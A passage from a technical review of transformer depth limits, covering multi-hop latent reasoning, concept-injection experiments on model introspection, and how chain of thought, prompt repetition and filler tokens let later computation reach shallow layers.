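
One experiment tested whether early recall at the end of the question affects the answer. It took individual states from a run in which noise had corrupted the question's subject and inserted them into a normal run. In GPT-J, inserting them in shallow layers at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than inserting them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. The early appearance of the answer therefore seems to matter less in Llama 3 8B, even though that is the model where the answer most clearly appears first.

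The two accounts make different predictions:

| | The bridge entity arrives too late | Recall is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | Bridge before answer | The answer can come first |
| Failed questions | The bridge appears in deeper layers | Later facts appear less often |
| Back-patching a state that does not yet contain the bridge | Helps only if the extra layers then find it in time | Can help by strengthening the answer directly |
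| Improving the shallow layers, with no new path | Helps only if the bridge then arrives earlier | Helps |

The order of appearance favours the weak-recall account for longer chains in Llama 3 8B, but provides little evidence about two-hop questions. Results from failed questions are consistent with both accounts. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity later in four models and less often in four, while Liu and colleagues found that later facts were harder to read when the model failed. Repeating the back-patching experiment and sorting the results by whether the patched state already contained the bridge entity would better distinguish the two accounts.

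Training a model's shallow layers can make it much better at multi-hop questions, even without a path back from deeper layers. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) adds small trainable adapters (LoRAs) to otherwise frozen models without changing the number of layers. After training on two- to five-hop questions about fictional entities, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 97.4%, and its accuracy on six-hop questions, which were not part of the training, rose from 23% to 88%. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions with supporting text, adapters in early layers raised accuracy by 9 to 18 points in three models, while adapters in late layers raised it by less than one point in two of them and by 10.7 points in the third.

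The same stack of layers can therefore learn to avoid many multi-hop failures. Computing the bridge entity too late may still be the immediate cause of these failures, because the adapters may work by making it available sooner. In the adapter tests, the facts were in the prompt, whereas Biran and colleagues tested facts stored in the model's weights.

### Writing deep states back into a frozen model

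Back-patching chooses the layers separately for each question, after the fact. Mozer and colleagues' method Recirculation, also from 2026, fixes the layers in advance. After a first pass, it adds part of the state from a deep layer $s$ to the state at a shallower layer $d$ and runs the model again. Ye and colleagues, whose *Write Back the Δ* builds on this method, give the step as

$$\tilde h_i^{d} = \beta\, h_i^{d} + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert h_i^{d}\rVert}{\lVert h_i^{s}\rVert}\, h_i^{s}$$

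where the fraction scales the deep state to the size of the shallow one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the proportions of the mixture. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, they wrote the state from layer 11 back to layer 4 with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The model's weights do not change.

In Ye and colleagues' tests of five models on ten collections of text, Recirculation lowered average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 8 to 24%. It raised accuracy on two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points in the three models tested, far less than the 32 to 66% that back-patching corrected. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA differ from the back-patching questions because they supply the facts in passages of text, but much of the gap probably arises because Recirculation has to use the same pair of layers for every question.

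Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to what Recirculation writes back. The residual stream is a running sum, so the deep state still contains much of what the shallow layer already had. They therefore write back only the difference, which is what the layers in between have added:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{s} - h_i^{d}$$

A test of this compared three vectors in four models, keeping the layers, strength and scaling the same. Writing back the full deep state lowered perplexity by 3.5 to 3.8%, and writing back the difference lowered it by 5.1 to 7.8%. Writing the shallow state back to itself made predictions slightly worse. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from what the deeper layers computed, not merely from disturbing the shallow ones.

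Their full method, ReFlux, adds a small network that chooses, for each block of text, which pairs of layers to connect and how strongly. They trained this router on about 12,000 passages and left the model frozen. Accuracy on the two multi-hop sets rose by an average of 4.7 points. On HotpotQA, for example, Qwen3-8B improved from 57.2% to 61.7%. The average gain over all eight benchmarks was 2.1 to 2.3 points.

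This version runs every token through the model twice, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Two comparisons suggest that it doesn't. A method that simply repeats some of the middle layers changed multi-hop accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.5 points, though it used only about 1.2 to 1.3 times the normal computation. A streaming version of ReFlux runs each token once and gives it the difference computed at the previous token. It still gained 3.2 to 4.6 points while using essentially the same computation as the original model. (Other researchers train models with such connections from the start.)

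The router's training is another possible explanation. When Ye and colleagues trained a router that wrote back full states instead of differences, Gemma 3 4B did no better on average than with no feedback. However, they ran this check on science questions, where ReFlux's gains were about half as large as on the multi-hop sets.

*Write Back the Δ* is decent evidence that frozen models can use deep results in shallower layers, even though they never could during training. The method removed 7 to 11% of the errors on multi-hop questions. The remaining errors may have other causes, or a frozen model may be unable to fully use a connection it was not trained with. The experiments also did not measure whether the corrected questions were those where the model had computed the bridge entity too late.

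### How well current models combine facts without writing

A model that writes out its reasoning can write "John Lennon" and then look up his wife from that text. To measure what models can do without written reasoning, researchers require an immediate answer. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 open models this way, with their reasoning mode switched off. For three of them, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, it compared questions that relied on facts in the weights with questions that relied on facts in the prompt. The questions that relied on the weights used only facts that the model could recall individually.

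| Number of hops | Facts in the weights | Facts in the prompt, under invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | – | at least 94% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% (Kimi) |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

The dependency rule may explain the gap. A fact in the prompt leaves keys and values in every layer, so the model can look it up at whatever depth it computes the bridge entity, whereas a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem depth-local storage and finds that models that loop through the same layers suffer less from it. The weak-recall account could also explain the gap, since reading a fact from the prompt is presumably more reliable than recalling it from the weights.

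Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains every fact they need. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same three models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following one chain, because the model has to consider several branches and exclude direct neighbours.

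How a model learned its facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two of those facts but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact from their original training. The number of layers therefore can't be the only cause of two-hop failures.

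Proprietary models have become considerably better at answering multi-hop questions without chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. These results date from January 2026, so they probably understate what the best models can do now. The Gemini scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong.

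One of his comparisons shows how much harder a lookup becomes when it depends on an earlier result. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, in 85.7% of cases, but it could name the element whose atomic number was the sum in only 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Both models can presumably name an element from its number almost every time, so the extra step should have lowered accuracy only slightly if the sum had been available where they look up elements. Either the sum is computed too late for that lookup, or it is in a form that the lookup cannot use.

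Another comparison fits the weak-recall account better. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on the two- and three-hop questions come from prompts in which Greenblatt added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. Without it, Opus 4 answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly instead of 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 46% instead of 60%. The filler is part of the fixed prompt, so it adds positions but no path from deep layers to shallow ones, and no route from the question to the answer passes through more layers. For at least 14% of the questions, each model therefore had enough layers without the filler and failed for some other reason. The added positions give a model more places to attempt recall, although the extra parallel work could instead let the bridge entity form in fewer layers.

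## Which internal states a model can report, by layer

A model's reports about its own processing are harder to check than its answers to multi-hop questions, because researchers usually don't know which internal state a correct report would describe. Concept injection gets round this by putting a known state into the network. Researchers add a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, to the hidden states after one layer, and ask the model whether it notices anything:

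$$\tilde h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell} + \alpha\, v_c^{\ell}$$

Here $v_c^{\ell}$ is the vector for concept $c$ at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the injection strength. The prompt text stays the same, so it contains no clue to the injection.

Under the dependency rule, injecting a state at a later layer leaves fewer layers to register it and prepare a report. Researchers can vary the injection layer to measure how late a state can arise and still influence what the model reports.

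### Injected concepts in Claude

Lindsey (2026) introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and ran it on nine Claude models. He computed the vector for a word by recording the hidden state just before the model replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued to the end of the reply.

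Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the network, not through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not merely translate the state into words.

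The fourth is the hardest to establish. A vector for love might lead a model to complete "I am thinking about" with "love" just by making that word more probable. Answering "yes" to a question about unexpected thoughts requires a further step, since the vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey treats such answers as indirect evidence and does not identify the representation itself.

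Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so a report was good evidence that a concept had been injected.

The model reported injected concepts most successfully when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the network. With deeper injections, it sometimes wrote the concept's name without recognising anything unusual, or recognised it only afterwards. Once, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated phrase, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. By the time of that report, token feedback had made the written word available to every layer. Lindsey does not count such cases, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

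The decline for deeper injections fits the idea that a report needs some layers after the injection. But if the number of remaining layers were the only factor, the shallowest injections would be the easiest to report, and they weren't. One reason may be that Lindsey extracted each vector at the layer where he injected it. In a shallow layer, the state just before the reply may not yet contain much about the word in the request, so the vector would hardly represent the concept.

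The best layer also depends on what the model has to report. In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread at positions before the word, the model more often claimed to have intended the word. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so the model seems to compare the word with its own earlier states. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network and was ineffective at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts.

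### Locating an injection among ten sentences

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could locate an injected vector. They showed it ten short sentences and injected the vector at the tokens of one of them. They also wrote the start of the reply, which stated that the model had detected a thought and left only the sentence number to fill in. The model chose the right number in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

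This worked only for shallow injections. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. With the best injection strength for each layer, accuracy was 88% at layer 2, 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, and it fell to chance beyond layer 8. In a second task, the model had to choose which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, so guessing would give 50%. It was right up to 83% of the time for injections at layer 3 but averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30.

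Hahami and colleagues explain this by the number of layers left after the injection. They gave the model five sentences, injected into one of them at layer 2, and measured how attention from the final position changed. In every trial, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. But when the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the final position's hidden state, the correct sentence number ranked first in only 28% of cases at layer 4, rising to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, with chance at 20%. Attention can therefore locate the injection almost immediately, but the model needs many more layers to turn this into an answer, and an injection at layer 20 would leave too few.

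However, the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation. An injection at layer 11 leaves 20 layers, more than the 18 between layer 2 and layer 20, yet the model located such injections no better than chance. Which layers remain may matter more. If layers 3 to 10 compare the sentences, an injection at layer 11 comes too late for them to use.

They also found that the disturbance shrinks from layer to layer, and suggest this as a second reason why late injections fail. This explanation seems less convincing, because a later injection passes through fewer layers that could shrink it. Another possible cause is that hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length disturbs a deep layer less. Hahami and colleagues tried injection strengths from 2 to 20, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They suggest testing looped models, which would have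 more steps to form an answer.

### Deciding to report before finding the position

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, controlled for injection strength by scaling each injection to the magnitude of the hidden state it altered. They tested every layer of three models, and injections in the first four layers still gave the best results.

Their prompt lists ten labeled words and tells the model that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model has to answer with that word's label or with "none". The researchers took the highest-scoring of these eleven answers at the first output position, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. The labels were digits, letters or number words, either in order or shuffled. The table averages accuracy over these six versions, and layer numbers again start at 0.

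| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 36 | 32 | 48 |
| Layer of injection | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right position, with an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None", without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Layers searched for gate heads | 17–23 | 13–16 | 21–28 |
| Layer of router heads | 24 | 17 | 29 |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy varied widely around the averages. Gemma located 84% of injections when the labels were digits in order, but only 39% when they were shuffled number words. The conditions were also favourable, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary tests, and the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the original hidden states.

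They then examined the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. In the middle layers, trials where the model would answer "none" began to separate from trials where it would name a position. The states formed distinct clusters for the ten positions only in later layers, abruptly at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma.

The researchers searched the layers just before that change for what controls the choice between "none" and a position. In each model, they selected the 32 attention heads (3 to 4% of the total) whose combined outputs most affected this choice, and called them gate heads. Copying these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one raised the share of answers that named a position from 11% to 42% in Qwen, from 37% to 69% in Llama and from 12% to 63% in Gemma.

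In the layer where the clusters appear, one or two router heads in each model help select the position. They attend to the token just after the injected word, which has picked up traces of the injection from that word. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word, the model named that other word's position in 63% of trials in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

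The next experiment combined interventions on the two kinds of heads. It either replaced their outputs with those from a run without an injection, or replaced only the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection. The table gives the share of trials in which the model answered "none".

| Intervention | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, no change to the heads | 38% | 25% | 24% |
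| Injection, router heads reset | 49% | 32% | 38% |
| Injection, gate heads reset | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Injection, gate heads reset, router heads supplied with a location | 76% | 54% | 74% |
| No injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Resetting the gate heads suppressed the models' reports, and supplying a location did little to restore them. In another test, the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one position, while the router heads received outputs from an injection at a different position. The models named the router heads' injection position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' injection position in 3 to 5%.

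These models therefore begin computing whether to report a disturbance before the final position clearly represents the disturbance's location. In Qwen, the gate heads in layers 17 to 23 cannot use what the router heads retrieve later, in layer 24. Similarly, in Gemma 2, an early recognition signal influences how much the model later retrieves about a person. In both cases, a general estimate forms first and affects how the model processes more specific information.

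This does not establish that the location becomes available too late for the gate heads to use. The injection altered the states near the chosen word from the first few layers on, so the gate heads could in principle have read the location there. The clustering method detects only prominent differences, and a trained probe might have found the position at the final token in an earlier layer. The researchers looked for gate heads only below the layer with the router heads, so they would have missed any above it. Resetting the router heads alone raised the share of "none" by 6 to 14 percentage points, so later layers clearly have some influence on the decision.

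At least 11 layers follow the router heads in every model. The architecture allows those layers to override the gate heads once the location is available, but they mostly don't. Like the late refusal signals that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the location information arrives early enough to change the answer but has too little influence to do so.

The gate heads also help explain why models detect some concepts more readily than others. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as poorly located ones, but the gate heads' queries picked up 1.2 to 1.8 times as much of the change. Whether a model reports a state thus depends partly on how well the state's effect on the keys matches these queries.

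### A default "no"

A similar division appears between detecting an injected concept and naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers. To test naming separately, the researchers started the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought about something, and let the model fill in the concept. Naming improved as the injection moved towards the last layers. This is consistent with the number of layers left after the injection playing a role, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely almost directly, but the model needs further computation to notice that the vector is out of place.

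They traced detection, for injections at layer 37, to two kinds of features in the feed-forward parts. The first kind, evidence carriers, number in the hundreds of thousands and are most common in layer 38, right after the injection. Each responds weakly to particular concepts or kinds of disturbance. Evidence carriers suppress the second kind, a smaller group of gate features in layers 45 to 61. Gate features push the answer towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Restoring the main gate features to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Imposing their suppressed activity on a run without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

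An injection above layer 45 could not influence the most important of these gate features, which is in layer 45. Attention heads mattered little in this experiment. They probably mattered more in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, who placed the vector at a single earlier word, because attention had to carry any trace of it to the final position.

Much of the failure to report seems to come from the threshold for answering "yes". When Macar and colleagues removed a hidden-state direction that underlies refusals, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to every run raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false reports. The added vector creates no new path between layers, so the information must already have been available to the layers that determine the answer.

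The ability to detect an injection also depends on training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, still could not tell the two cases apart after learning from example replies, and could do so only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

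### Reading an earlier injection from the KV cache

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open 64-layer model, while it processed a prewritten first exchange and filled its KV cache. They removed the injection before asking about it in a second exchange. Because the text was the same with and without the injection, the model could detect it only through the keys and values that the deeper layers had stored.

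With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

The final answer understates the evidence of the injection in earlier layers. When the researchers read the intermediate layers through the unembedding, the injection began to favour "yes" at about layer 48 and had its largest effect in layers 58 to 62. Much of the effect then disappeared in the last two or three layers. The signal may exist before layer 48 in a form that the unembedding cannot read, but that does not easily explain the decline at the end. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same pattern in two much larger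 models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the injection had often multiplied the probability of "yes" relative to "no" by 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the signal fades because training may have taught models to deny having internal states. This explanation would fit Gemma's default "no", but they did not test it.

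### A shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, this bias explains all of the apparent detection. Hahami and colleagues first obtained 97.3% accuracy on a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts, where the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19. The same injection raised that score by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

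Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. But a question with an obvious answer is a lenient control, because a push towards "yes" may be too weak to change that answer but strong enough to change an uncertain one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on obvious questions, but shifts of up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, answers to those questions shifted more than answers to the question about the injection.

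Lederman and Mahowald used controls closer to the original question. At many layers, Qwen3 235B was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report one in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those layers it still reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the control claims, so a general shift toward answering yes explains only part of the effect there.

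Other evidence counts against the idea that the reports come from a single bias towards "yes". If one direction in the hidden states caused the reports, a vector and its opposite could not both produce them. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. Gemma reported both injections in 23% of pairs. The tasks with ten sentences or ten words are harder still to explain this way, because a bias towards "yes" would not help the model pick the right sentence or word.

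### Detecting an anomaly

Models often detect that something is unusual but fail to identify it. When Qwen3 235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt in some trials. This barely changed detection, but for injections in the deeper half of the network, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The name apparently came more from the injection's continuing effect on each new word than from the model inspecting its earlier state.

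Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models that report injected thoughts may be detecting any irregularity, including one in the text. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its hidden states. When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B also classified many of these prompts as injections. When the models could also answer that the text had been manipulated, they did not reliably distinguish manipulated text from injected thoughts.

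Two controls from Zou and colleagues answer part of this objection. When the concept word itself replaced one of the ten words, without an injection, the models picked its position in at most 11% of trials. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more position reports than no injection. So the models do not respond to every large disturbance. But the replacement word hardly stands out in a list of unrelated words, and the comparison with random vectors favours the concept vectors, which Zou and colleagues had selected because the models located them well. Lindsey, by contrast, found that strong random vectors led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials.

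These models have not shown that they can tell a disturbance in their own processing from an odd prompt. The distinction matters for self-monitoring because a model that has failed to recall a fact should decline to answer, while one that has received a strange question might ask what the user means.

The rest of the dispute is about definitions. Zou and colleagues accept anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not translate it directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues require a second-order process, meaning a computation that is about another computation and can fail separately from it. They point out that a model also reads its hidden states when it classifies the mood of a review, which nobody calls introspection. They consider the circuit in Gemma 3 27B a first step towards evidence of a second-order process, but say it could equally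 be an ordinary anomaly detector. Nelson and Narens's definition of monitoring is less demanding, since it requires only information about the process, whatever mechanism supplies it.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues had models learn from examples to predict labels computed from the models' own hidden states. In one version, the labels came from a probe that distinguished descriptions of right and wrong actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels, so that its output still depended on the hidden states but no longer on whether the action was wrong. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always guessing the most common label. They had probably succeeded before by judging whether the described actions were wrong, which requires no more access to their own states than any other task does.

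A natural late signal, such as failed recall, would probably be harder to report than an injected concept, since it would usually be weaker and the model would have no instructions to look for it. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

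## Chain of thought and second readings of the text

Claude Opus 4.1 once reported an injected thought about amphitheatres only after it had written the word, and Lindsey did not count this as introspection. But reading its own output is still a good way for a model to catch its mistakes. Current reasoning models can read the chain of thought they write before answering, which is often thousands of tokens long. Each of those tokens lets the deep layers influence the shallow ones on later passes.

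### How a written doubt reaches the shallow layers

Suppose someone asks a 60-layer model when the astronomer Johannes Kepler published his *Rudolphine Tables*. The right answer is 1627, but the model writes "1632" in its reasoning, adds "I am not sure of this date" and then checks it. The process might go like this:

1. At the last token of "1632", layer 40 computes a state which indicates that recall of the year was weak. Through attention, only layers 41 to 60 can read this state.
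2. The model writes a full stop. At that position, layers 41 to 60 read the signal from the KV cache and raise the probability that the next word is "I".
3. The sampling routine draws "I", and its embedding enters at the bottom of the network. The deep layers can still read the original signal, and they continue the sentence with "am not sure of this date".
4. The words "not sure" are now part of the text. At every later position, attention can read them from the first layer on.
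5. Layers 10 to 15, which store facts about Kepler, now process a text that calls for a check. They retrieve the year of his death, 1630, and the model writes it down.
6. Both years are now in the text, so even shallow layers can compare them. Kepler can't have published a book two years after he died, and the model tries again and writes "1627".

Layers 10 to 15 had no access to the doubt when the model first wrote "1632", because the doubt arose in higher layers, but they do have access to it by step 5. Similarly, a model may recognise that a request is harmful only after its own output has made the subject clear.

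The sentence carries very little of what layer 40 computed. Once the model has written "I am not", the rest is almost certain, so nearly all the information lies in the choice to start the sentence. If the model expresses a doubt after one date in ten, that choice carries less than half a bit on average. It indicates that something may be wrong with the date, but not what. The state at layer 40 may also have contained 1627 as a close second candidate, but the shallow layers can't use that unless the model writes it down too. (Some newer designs feed back a vector instead of a word to avoid this loss.)

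A model may also have learned to write "I am not sure" or "let me check" at certain points in a text because people often do, whatever its deep layers have computed. The first layer receives the same embeddings whether or not the words reflect a signal from the deep layers.

Writing also makes the chain of computation longer. If a model with $L$ layers writes $t$ tokens before its answer, the longest path from the prompt to the answer passes through

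$$D = (t+1)\,L$$

layers, because each written token starts another pass. With 60 layers and ten written tokens, that makes 660. Tang and Lu call this length the effective depth. Every 60 layers, however, the path has to squeeze through a single token.

### Reading the prompt twice

A model can also read a question twice without writing anything, if the prompt is repeated. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this in February and March 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were told not to reason in writing. Sending the whole prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly lowered it. The significance threshold was lenient ($p < 0.1$), but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant differences, roughly half of them losses.

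Repeating the prompt helps because a transformer cannot attend to later text. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes the options without the question. In the second copy, every option can attend to the question in the first copy. As this explanation predicts, repetition helped more when the options came first than when the question did. The largest gain reported in detail came on a test that gave the model 50 names and asked for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt did not help.

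Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough. In *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024), repeating only the question did not change accuracy on three sets of reading and trivia questions. This would not have given the model a second reading of any accompanying passage, which may explain why it did not help.

Repetition does not open a route from deep layers to shallow ones. Suppose that a late signal first appears after layer 40 at the end of the first copy. At any position in the second copy, the layers can then read the following:

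| Layer in the second copy | What attention can read from the first copy | Can it include the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The embeddings of the words | No |
| 2 to 40 | States after layers 1 to 39 | No |
| 41 to 60 | States after layers 40 to 59 | Yes |

A second copy of the text is subject to the same limit as any other later position. Its words were fixed before the first pass began, so no token carries anything back to layer 1. However, layer 2 can use more of the text in the second copy than in the first, so a signal that first formed at layer 40 might form again at layer 20. The original signal still never reaches the layers below the one where it formed.

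### Extra positions with nothing on them

Filler tokens, such as rows of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, add positions but not even a second copy of the words. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, compared them with repetition on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, except in the last row:

| Condition | Problems solved |
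|---|---|
| Problem stated once | 45.2% |
| Problem stated five times | 51.2% |
| Problem, then the numbers 1 to 300 | 51.0% |
| Problem, then the numbers 1 to 3,000 | 50.2% |
| Problem, then up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning | 90.6% |

Filler and repetition each raised the score by about six points, and written reasoning raised it by 45. The row with 3,000 numbers suggests that the amount of computation does not explain most of this difference. The gain from repetition also levelled off on a set of arithmetic problems, where Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 59.9% with five and 59.9% with forty. A limit on the number of sequential steps would produce this pattern. But developers train models to reason in writing and presumably not to use filler, so the models may also be bad at using the extra positions.

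The effect varies a good deal between models. On the arithmetic problems, ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, while filler lowered it to 31.8%. GPT-4o gained nothing from either. DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, also showed no clear gain on these problems, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations in which each variable depends on the one before. The paper found smaller gains on other tasks, such as from 61% to 70% on questions that ask for the last letter of a name the model must first recall, like the name of Haryana's capital.

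They mainly wanted to know what happens at the filler positions, so they applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states at every layer and position and looked for the intermediate values of each calculation. For the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

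The model's answer also depends on what the filler positions contain. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that required adding the same number to different recalled facts, then replaced the keys and values at one question's filler positions with those from the other. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer rose from around 96th place among the candidate tokens to around 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs.

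They then compared how DeepSeek V3 arranges a calculation with no filler, with 25 dots as filler, and with written reasoning. Without filler, the steps for solving a system of equations all appeared at the answer position, with later steps in deeper layers. With dots, the steps spread out over the filler positions, but later steps were still in deeper layers. With written reasoning, each step appeared just before the model wrote it.

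This is what the dependency rule predicts. A result available only after layer 30 at one dot can feed the next step only in layer 31 or deeper, whichever dot that step occurs at. Dots let the model spread its work across more positions, but every step still uses up some of the remaining depth. Once the model has written a value as a token, the next step can start again from layer 1. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task, not a demonstration that the two computations follow different algorithms. It agrees well with the architecture but doesn't establish how the model arranges its computation on other tasks.

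Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts when the instructions and examples asked for it. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting. The model emits these tokens, so token feedback is possible in principle. But if the next token is always another dot, its entropy is close to zero and it can carry almost no information about the deep states. The gain must come from the extra positions, as it does when someone else supplies the filler.

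Extra positions are most useful for work that a model can do in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The network can test many triples at once, and filler tokens helped it more as the lists grew to 12 items, the longest they tried. The researchers point out that filler, unlike written reasoning, should not let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰.

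### Drafting an answer and then judging it

In the third procedure, the model writes an answer and then assesses it. This lets information from the deep layers reach the earlier ones, because the deep layers influenced the choice of every word in the draft, and every layer can read those words during the assessment.

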